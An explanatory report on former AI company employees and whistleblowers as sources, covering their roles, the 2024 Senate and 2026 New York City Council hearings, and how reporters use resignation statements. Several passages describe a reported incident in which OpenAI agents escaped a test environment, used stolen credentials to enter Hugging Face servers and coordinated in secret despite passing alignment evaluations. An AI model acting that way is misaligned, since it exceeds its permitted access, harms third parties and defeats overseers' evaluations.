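# Former AI Employees and Whistleblowers as Sources on AI Companies' Safety

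## Who counts as an AI insider, and what insiders have said in public

An AI insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director of an artificial intelligence company who speaks about it from that position. Insiders have criticised their employers in public since at least 2020, in open letters, resignation posts, complaints to regulators and testimony. Lawmakers and reporters turn to them to learn how seriously a company takes safety, because few other people have seen its work.

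Most of these people come from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies train the most capable general AI models, each of which can write software, answer questions and operate a computer. At its October 2026 hearing on AI safety, the New York City Council also questioned staff from Meta and subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which did not attend, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

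Much of what insiders argue about has not happened yet, and they use specialized terms to discuss it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do any intellectual work a human can do. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, though Fortune (2024) used a stricter definition, requiring it to exceed all humans combined. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend and no others.

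Outsiders see little of a company's safety work because most of it happens before the model is released. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, check whether it behaves as intended, argue over what counts as a pass and choose safeguards. The public then gets the finished model and whatever the company publishes about it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It objected that companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems and protections but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

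California later enacted SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. But legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the material that must be made public. Summaries of those assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential.

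Outsiders also depend on the company for news of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Outsiders learned a good deal about the incident because OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

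### Five roles

News reports often use one word for everyone who speaks from inside the AI industry. Three former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Jacob Coxon (formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic) and Alex Turner (formerly of Google DeepMind), testified at a New York City Council hearing. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, introduced all three as "high-profile whistleblowers", and the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, used the same word. The Associated Press, in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), used "insiders", a vaguer and therefore safer term.

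The term "AI insider" covers at least five roles: whistleblower, leaker, employee who resigned, employee who was dismissed, and company director. "Whistleblower" and "leaker" describe where the information went, while the other three describe the person's job or how it ended. One person can therefore fill several roles at once, and some have.

A whistleblower, in the strict sense, reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. In the clearest AI case, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received a letter in July 2024 on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter referred to a formal complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, contracts that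 forbid revealing a company's confidential information. The whistleblowers alleged that these agreements were illegally restrictive. A month later Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company had changed the agreements.

Whether such a report is a protected disclosure, meaning that the law shields it from retaliation, depends on what it contains and who receives it. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) gives the text of one such rule, which was part of SB 53. The rule bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include reporters or the public.

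*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, interprets the law as protecting every employee who reports a breach of it. Under this reading, reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are protected only if they come from "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many people. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argued for a federal bill with a lower threshold, which Congress had not passed when they wrote in August 2026.

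A leaker passes confidential material to an outsider without permission, usually to a reporter and usually anonymously. Companies also use the word as an accusation. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as "reportedly fired for leaking information". Aschenbrenner says the material contained nothing confidential, and that the company had already reprimanded him for taking a memo about its poor security to the board. If so, he was a dismissed employee, not a leaker, and had earlier done something close to whistleblowing, since a board can act on a security memo.

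An employee who resigns with a public statement need not disclose anything in it. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligence, left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, includes both quotations, and neither contains a fact that an investigator could look up. Other statements do contain such facts, such as Turner's July 2026 essay on leaving Google DeepMind, which described his attempt to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon. He later told the Council that he had sent the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

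When a company fires an employee, it chooses the timing and gives a reason, which the two sides then dispute. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI's accusation comes close to calling the three leakers, but OpenAI itself had brought in METR as an evaluator.

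A former director served on the board, which can hire and fire the chief executive. Directors learn about the company mainly from management and staff, and most have never trained or tested a model there.

### Kokotajlo, Toner and Coxon

Kokotajlo is best described as an employee who resigned with a statement. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him from criticising the company, and so put at risk equity that Time valued at about $2 million.

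The word "whistleblower" is harder to justify on the public record. When Kokotajlo and others released their letter in June 2024, Platformer's article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time.

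Kokotajlo's testimony in New York, which he gave under subpoena, does not settle the matter either. He told council members that "it took days for OpenAI to find out" about the Hugging Face break-in, but he had left the company more than two years before he testified and could not have witnessed the incident as an employee.

Helen Toner is easy to classify. She is a former director of OpenAI, not a former employee. She sat on the board that removed Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he came back, but she was never on the company's staff. The witness list for the September 2024 Senate hearing of insiders, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's page *Oversight of AI* (2024), gives only her post at a Georgetown University research centre, so a reader who knew nothing else would take her for an academic.

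Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. Judging by his interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he was an employee who resigned with a statement rather than a whistleblower, although the article's headline uses that word. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

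Reporters have also disagreed about Coxon's job. ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), called him a former safety researcher, while the Associated Press called him an engineer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a vast body of data. Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions three years "working at the lab", but according to the story, he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months.

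The whistleblower label fits him better from 5 October, when he told council members weighing ten bills on AI that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He had left the industry a month earlier and was describing a possible danger to people who could legislate about it. Whether that makes him a whistleblower depends on how specific a disclosure has to be, and reasonable people could disagree.

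### Observation, appraisal and forecast

Insiders make three kinds of claims, often together, and a speaker's role does not tell a listener which kind they are making. Suppose a tester leaves a company and gives an interview.

- Observation, a report of what the person saw: "My team asked for six weeks to test the model, and management gave us nine days."
- Appraisal, a judgement of the company's conduct: "Management treats safety testing as a formality."
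- Forecast, a statement of what the person expects to happen: "Within five years this company will build a system that it cannot switch off."

An email could confirm or refute the tester's claim about nine days, but it couldn't settle whether nine days was negligent, because two people who agree on every date may still disagree about that. The forecast can't be checked yet, and a tester who describes the schedule accurately may still be bad at predicting the next five years.

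The New York testimony, as Stan reported it, fits these categories fairly well. Turner's account of the 25 pages is an observation. Kokotajlo's view that the laboratories' ability to spot misaligned AI is poor and getting worse is an appraisal. Turner and Coxon also made forecasts. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control on the current path. Coxon's remark about code mixes observation and appraisal, since who writes the code is a matter of fact and "very carefully" is partly a matter of standards.

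In his resignation posts, Coxon wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. This is a claim about what his colleagues forecast, so it can be checked by asking them, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast itself. According to Lichtenberg, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, responded publicly that he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. His answer is good support for Coxon's report of what people in the industry believe, but much weaker support for the belief itself, which Hubinger may hold for the same reasons as Coxon.

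### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

Lichtenberg begins the story of safety-motivated exits with Geoffrey Hinton in 2023, but two departures from Google's AI ethics team came earlier.

- December 2020 and February 2021: Timnit Gebru leaves Google, in what she calls a firing and Google calls a resignation; Google then dismisses Margaret Mitchell.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google in order to speak freely about AI risk.
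- November 2023: OpenAI's board, with Helen Toner among its members, removes Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resign.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees publish the "right to warn" letter.
- 17 September 2024: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds its hearing on insiders' perspectives.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic.
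- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- 5 October 2026: Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testify before the New York City Council.
- 9 October 2026: OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

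## Why lawmakers call former insiders as witnesses

Lawmakers have centered at least two major hearings on former AI company employees, one in the US Senate in September 2024 and one in New York's City Hall in October 2026. Both times, they explained why they wanted these witnesses, and in doing so they assumed a lot about what former insiders know and why they speak.

### The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024

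Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the Senate hearing. They led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and this was its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified at the first, in May 2023. The two senators also had a draft framework for an AI law that would license companies that do high-risk AI development, set up an independent oversight body, require companies to disclose when they use AI, and make them liable for harm.

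*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the full hearing, including the senators' opening remarks. Hawley said that the executives who had testified before "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and that the new witnesses did not have quite the same interest in "painting that rosy picture". Before putting all four witnesses under oath, Blumenthal told them that they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues" and thanked them for having "the courage to come forward".

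In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) drew on her two and a half years on OpenAI's board. She said that many scientists and engineers at the leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three, and that these same people thought it could be extremely dangerous. Yet some companies, she wrote,
set a launch date first and then fitted in whatever safety work they could. Her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She asked Congress for transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, public money for research on measuring and controlling AI, a system of independent auditors, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government, and clearer rules on liability when AI does damage.

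William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on the team that became its Superalignment group, made the most specific allegation of the afternoon. Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that his team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and share the results. He also wanted employees to have a clear point of contact in government and legal protection when they report a serious risk, even if the company has broken no law.

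Margaret Mitchell, a former researcher at Microsoft and Google, was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face when she testified. At Google she helped introduce model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She said that companies find it useful to have ethics and safety teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions. She also said that staff who prevent harm struggle to win promotion because they cannot prove that the harm would have happened. Her requests were mostly about records and research. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a Princeton CITP account by someone who attended, lists the four stages of development she wanted companies to document: preparing the data, training, evaluation and deployment.

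David Evan Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He said neither team still existed. He argued that voluntary restraint fails because a less careful competitor takes the business. For example, he said, Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, while he was there, and TikTok filled the gap. He asked for licensing, liability, and hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated content that show its origin. He had also watched lobbyists in California persuade legislators, late in the process, to replace "shall" with "may".

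These four people had different concerns. Saunders feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Harris worked on bias, elections and harm to children. Harris said he had attended conferences with researchers trying to stop AI from eliminating humanity, and that they agreed almost entirely on policy.

### What the senators asked

None of the seven senators who questioned the witnesses asked for an internal document or for the name of someone who could confirm an account. None followed up on Saunders's claim that he could have stolen GPT-4, for example by asking when the security weaknesses existed, whether anyone had reported them, or what OpenAI did next. Committee staff may have asked about all this in private.

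Most of the time, the senators asked for policy advice instead. John Kennedy asked what a licence would achieve, and Amy Klobuchar asked about fake videos of election candidates. Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's announcement that it would use British users' posts to train its models, which Toner said she had seen only briefly. Alex Padilla asked about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but Toner had not seen the details. These were reasonable questions for an expert, but having been inside a company did little to qualify anyone to answer them.

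A few exchanges came closer to testing a claim. Blumenthal asked Harris whether safety teams had really shrunk at every company. Harris referred him to a report by Free Press, an advocacy group, and volunteered that TikTok was an exception because it had been hiring.

Blumenthal also asked Toner what she had in mind when she wrote about fragile guardrails, after acknowledging limits on what she could discuss. Toner gave two examples. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Later, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event, and some staff complained that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Reporters had already covered both incidents, and the second happened after Toner left the board.

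Hawley then read out part of Altman's testimony and asked whether it was accurate. The passage said that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, brings in outside experts and puts safety monitoring in place. Toner said that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the question was how much testing is enough and who decides. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast its research advanced. A witness bent on damaging OpenAI would have answered differently, which is a reason to trust her. Her answer also shows that little of the disagreement was about facts, since she and Altman could agree on what the company did and still disagree about whether it was adequate.

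The sharpest challenge to a witness came from another witness, Harris, who said that Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Stanford researchers, the makers of that image generator had trained it on images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell said she had not known this and offered to follow up. Blumenthal had named her employer when he introduced her, but the witness list on the Senate Judiciary Committee's page gives only her former post at Google. A former insider at one company can also be a current insider at another whose interests are at stake.

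Blumenthal himself did not distinguish carefully between the four witnesses when he said that all of them had left AI companies over concerns about safety. Saunders had said this about himself, but Google had dismissed Mitchell, Toner had lost her seat after the board failed to remove Altman, and Harris did not say at the hearing why he had left Meta. Blumenthal then read out Jan Leike's criticisms of OpenAI and asked whether the witnesses agreed, "based on your firsthand experiences". Saunders, who had worked for Leike, agreed, and so did Mitchell, although her experience was at other companies.

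### Frances Haugen's documents

Blumenthal had chaired a very different hearing with an insider three years earlier, on 5 October 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that the company knew its products were harming some users. Before she left, she had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. The *Wall Street Journal* had already published a series of articles based on them, and her lawyers had filed complaints with the SEC. In one slide, researchers at Facebook-owned Instagram had written that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

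Facebook responded by questioning how much Haugen could know. It said that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had told the senators more than six times that she had not worked on the subject they were asking about. These would be serious objections to a witness who relied on memory, but they did much less damage to Haugen because other Facebook employees had written the research and senators could read it themselves. Facebook had to argue about what the slides meant, for example by pointing out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. The documents largely settled what the company's researchers had found, leaving people to argue about how badly Facebook had behaved.

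The September 2024 testimony had no comparable support. Saunders attached the "right to warn" letter to his statement, and Harris attached reports by outside groups and a collection of quotations from chief executives. All of these documents were public. If OpenAI had denied the claim about GPT-4, senators would have had only one person's word to weigh against the company's.

An insider without documents can still be very useful to lawmakers, provided that someone follows up. Haugen took a considerable legal risk by copying documents. Few employees will do the same, and it would be unfair to blame them for that. Senators could have asked OpenAI for its security records themselves, and they knew roughly what to ask for from Saunders's testimony.

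### The New York hearing of 5 October 2026

The New York City Council questioned former insiders and company staff at the same hearing, five years to the day after Haugen testified. All 51 members sat as a Committee of the Whole, for the first time since 2022, to consider ten AI bills. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

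The speaker, Julie Menin, told Chen why she had called the former employees: "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That overstates their role, because AI company leaders have also warned of the dangers. Toner's 2024 testimony quotes a warning from Altman and an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is somewhere between 10 and 25%. Days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Associated Press reported, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Former staff were more useful to council members for explaining how the companies behave when their leaders believe AI might be dangerous.

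Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena, which is rare for the Council. A subpoena usually makes a witness look less eager for attention, but it is weak evidence of that here because both men had already criticised the industry in public.

Coxon described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, and said AI could nearly do it. His main worry was that staff no longer check AI-written code carefully, and it came from a job he had left only a month before.

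Kokotajlo, who now runs a research organisation, the AI Futures Project, argued more generally that aligning AI is more like psychology than engineering. Companies train their systems without really designing them, he said, so they find it hard to notice when something has gone wrong. A company in a hurry may believe it has solved the problem when it has only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later". He cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still coordinated in secret. This is a good argument, but its evidence came from what OpenAI had disclosed, so anyone who had followed the incident closely could have made it.

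Turner gave the most detailed account of events inside a company. He said the Pentagon contract he opposed placed no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, passed Turner's 25 pages of proposed terms to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner said they "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed the contract while they still had the document. Turner left the company in June 2026 and told the Council that he had felt ashamed of Hassabis and of working there.

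An investigator could check nearly all of this, including the contract's date and text and whether Turner's 25 pages reached Hassabis before Google signed. Turner knows what he wrote and sent, though he presumably learned from others how far Dafoe and Larter had got. If his account is right, Google was unwilling to delay a military contract until its own policy staff had finished reviewing the objections. That is worth knowing, but it is almost no evidence for his estimate that the chance of an AI takeover is about one in three.

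### What the companies' witnesses could not answer

Before the hearing, Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team. The other three sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta. According to Stan, Menin planned to take SpaceXAI to court for staying away.

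Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None gave a number. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best".

Her criticism seems harsh. Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that there was no agreed scientific method for assessing the risks of AI models, and the numbers that former employees give are personal judgements. Giving a probability doesn't show that a witness knows more than one who declines to. Dwyer also told council members that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep it under control. They could have asked whether OpenAI had made such a case for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and who had reviewed it.

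New York City's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, took a different approach by asking the companies which single guardrail they would resist most and why, according to his office's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders about Dangers and Safeguards* (2026). His office reasoned that lawmakers should pursue whatever the companies most want to avoid. That does not follow, since a company may resist a rule because it is expensive or badly designed. But company staff are likely to know the answer to the question.

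### The argument for believing insiders

The lawmakers at these hearings never set out a full argument for trusting former insiders. Their remarks and their questions suggest one with five premises:

1. Access: former insiders have seen how a company handles safety, and outsiders have not.
2. Cost: speaking out costs them money, work or friendships, so they probably would not do it unless they meant what they say.
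3. Freedom to speak: they are able to tell lawmakers what they know.
4. Independence: they reached their views separately, so several of them agreeing is stronger evidence than one person's word.
5. No distorting grievance: neither resentment nor self-interest has warped their accounts.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should generally believe former insiders about how seriously a company takes safety, and should believe them over its executives.

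Blumenthal emphasized the witnesses' access when he said that they "saw firsthand" what happened, and their personal sacrifice when he praised their courage. Hawley's remark about vested interests only partly addressed whether grievance might bias their testimony. He noted that they had little to gain from painting a rosy picture, but he did not ask whether any of them had something to gain from a gloomy one. The senators also knew that former insiders were only partly free to speak, since Toner told Hawley that she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

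Blumenthal relied on the unstated premise that the insiders' accounts were independent when he told the witnesses that they were "not alone" and cited Leike. Saunders's agreement with Leike is weaker support than it looks, because Leike managed him for much of Saunders's time at OpenAI. They had seen many of the same events and had probably discussed them.

Without access, even a sincere witness can only repeat what other people said. A witness who is not free to speak may still tell the truth, but lawmakers cannot conclude anything from what that witness leaves out. If four witnesses all learned of a problem from the same colleague, their testimony is worth little more than that colleague's.

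Even if all five premises hold, they justify relying on an insider's observations much more than on their assessments, and least of all on their forecasts. Having worked at a company helps little in predicting whether AI will escape human control, because that depends on technology that does not exist yet.

### How committees choose their witnesses

Lawmakers also call witnesses who will support what they already think. In *The Congressional Committee* (1954), the political scientist Ralph Huitt studied the 1946 Senate hearings on whether to extend price controls. He found that senators arrived with their views formed, accepted the facts that fitted those views, and challenged or ignored the rest.

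Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of about 74,000 congressional hearings and 755,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They found that partisan considerations affected how much committees sought information from outsiders and which outsiders they chose.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the September 2024 hearing together, so party rivalry does not explain it. They had agreed on a framework for an AI law, which Toner, Saunders and Harris all praised in their prepared statements. When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether government could regulate AI at all, Harris referred him to "the excellent Blumenthal-Hawley framework", and Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that." Near the end, Blumenthal said that if someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, "I wouldn't believe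 that person anyway". The panel included no former employee who thought a company had handled safety well.

A committee looking for four critics could have found them whether critics made up a tenth of departing staff or nine tenths. This weakens the impression that people who leave AI companies generally think alike, but it doesn't make Saunders's claim about GPT-4 any less likely to be true.

The senators' choice of witnesses was partly defensible, because executives had already testified at earlier hearings and these witnesses did not simply say what the chair wanted. Mitchell questioned whether building AGI was a sensible aim and warned that rules about how developers work could backfire. Still, the Senate heard Altman and his critics sixteen months apart, so neither could answer the other. New York improved on this by questioning both groups on one day.

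### Which proposals reached bills

Several of the witnesses' requests later appeared in bills, but it is hard to show that the witnesses were the reason. Licensing, liability and independent oversight were already in the senators' framework. Harris had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes before he testified. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing, and a federal court later blocked them.

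Senators who had attended the hearing introduced two bills in September 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal testing programme, similar to the outside testing Saunders had requested. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harm from AI products, a right Harris and Toner had wanted in some form.

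Whistleblower protection is the proposal most likely to have come from insiders. Blumenthal did not mention it when he summarised the framework, while Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for it. Saunders spoke from experience, telling the senators that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement not to criticise the company and that they would lose all their equity if they refused to sign. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the witnesses, joined him as sponsors. The bill would cover reports of serious dangers as well as breaches of law, addressing a gap that Saunders and Toner had described.

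Even here, the hearing was only one influence. The "right to warn" letter had made a similar complaint three months earlier, and Grassley was already pressing OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024. In New York, a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines was already before the Council when Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified.

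## How reporters use resignation statements

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and testified at New York's City Hall less than four weeks later. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of him before he quit. Before he testified, council members probably relied on news reports for information about him, including how long he had worked at each company and what he had seen there, and some of those reports were inaccurate.

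### Why a resignation makes news

A resignation statement gives a reporter on deadline most of what a story needs. It has a date, a name and a job title. The person resigning usually wants to be quoted, and the company's press office has had no chance to soften the statement. A current employee who wants to say the same thing may need anonymity, and then readers have to trust someone they can't identify.

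The sociologist Herbert Gans described these preferences in *Deciding What's News* (1979), after observing journalists at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time*. He found that they favoured sources who were authoritative, articulate and reliable, and he attributed much of this to lack of time. A reporter with only a few hours wants to use as few sources as will suffice, and a source with an impressive job seems to need less checking.

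Gaye Tuchman's *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) found that the newspaper reporters she studied treated "X said A" as a fact even when A was false, because they were vouching only that X had said it. Quoting people also let reporters put a judgement into a story without making it themselves. A news agency reporter can't write that Anthropic is gambling with people's lives, but can accurately report that a researcher who has just left the company says so, whether or not the accusation is true.

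A story about a resignation statement can run with very little reporting. Coxon did not answer messages from the Associated Press, so the agency took his views entirely from his posts. Neither company replied before the story came out. Relying on the posts was not improper, but readers couldn't learn from the story whether his description of the companies was accurate.

News editors also give more weight to quitting than to seniority. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling for "extreme caution", a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. Pachocki surely knew more than Coxon about OpenAI's plans. The *Wall Street Journal* gave his post one paragraph in its article about Coxon's resignation.

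### Five statements compared

Resignation statements differ a good deal in the information they give about a company. The table sorts the main claims from five of them into observation, appraisal and forecast. Jan Leike worked on safety at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma worked on it at Anthropic. Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, and Steven Adler spent four years there on safety research. Coxon worked on pretraining and announced his departure in seven posts on X.

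| Statement | Observation | Appraisal | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, May 2024 | His team was sometimes "struggling for compute" | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI is not on course to solve the hard safety problems |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish had become too tight for him | No frontier AI company is ready for AGI, and neither is the world | AI will not benefit everyone automatically |
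| Adler, January 2025 | Little beyond a list of what he had worked on | A race to AGI is "a very risky gamble" | The faster companies race, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time |
| Sharma, February 2026 | People at Anthropic face pressure to set aside "what matters most" | "The world is in peril" | Humanity will suffer unless its wisdom grows with its power |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Executives who sound measured in the press express fear privately | Neither company "is acting responsibly" | AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" |

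Some of these sentences could go in a different column. For instance, Leike's remark about shiny products implies that he saw particular decisions he thought were wrong, but he doesn't say which.

Leike's complaint about computing power is the most useful claim in the table. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so a reporter had a number to ask about. But people remember the line about shiny products. When Lichtenberg looked back at Leike's statement in 2026, he quoted that line and left out the one about compute. The choice is understandable, since the line is better phrased and takes less work to report. A reporter can simply quote an appraisal, but checking the compute claim requires finding someone who knows how many chips the team received.

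Brundage was the most careful of the five. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, then added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also distinguished being unready now from being on course to be unready when AGI arrives. The sentence is hardly an accusation in that context, but when quoted without those qualifications it sounds like a damning verdict from the man whose job was to prepare for AGI.

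Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 but said nothing publicly until 27 January 2025, the day investors' alarm about the Chinese company DeepSeek made American technology shares fall sharply. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would last until his retirement. There is no reason to doubt that he felt this, but readers learn almost nothing about OpenAI from it. He also said that no lab had a solution to alignment, which anyone who followed the published research could have said.

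Sharma's letter barely criticises his employer. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work at Anthropic and had achieved what he hoped to there. He attributed the peril to a "whole series of interconnected crises" and mentioned bioterrorism as well as AI. The *Journal* reported that he left to study poetry. Even so, Global News placed him in "a wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas", and Lichtenberg counted him among the people who left frontier companies over safety. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who saw only Lichtenberg's count would assume that Sharma had accused Anthropic of something.

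Coxon's posts contain 23 sentences. In three, he reports what his colleagues think or say: that they believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that executives admit to fears they play down in the press, and that Anthropic's staff feel they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Most of the rest are judgments, forecasts and appeals to fellow researchers. He identifies no meeting, document or decision inside either company, and the one incident he mentions, the Hugging Face attack, was already public.

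Coxon was also more measured than many summaries of him suggest. He complained that safety work at the two companies could not withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to run that race. He did not call either company's safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

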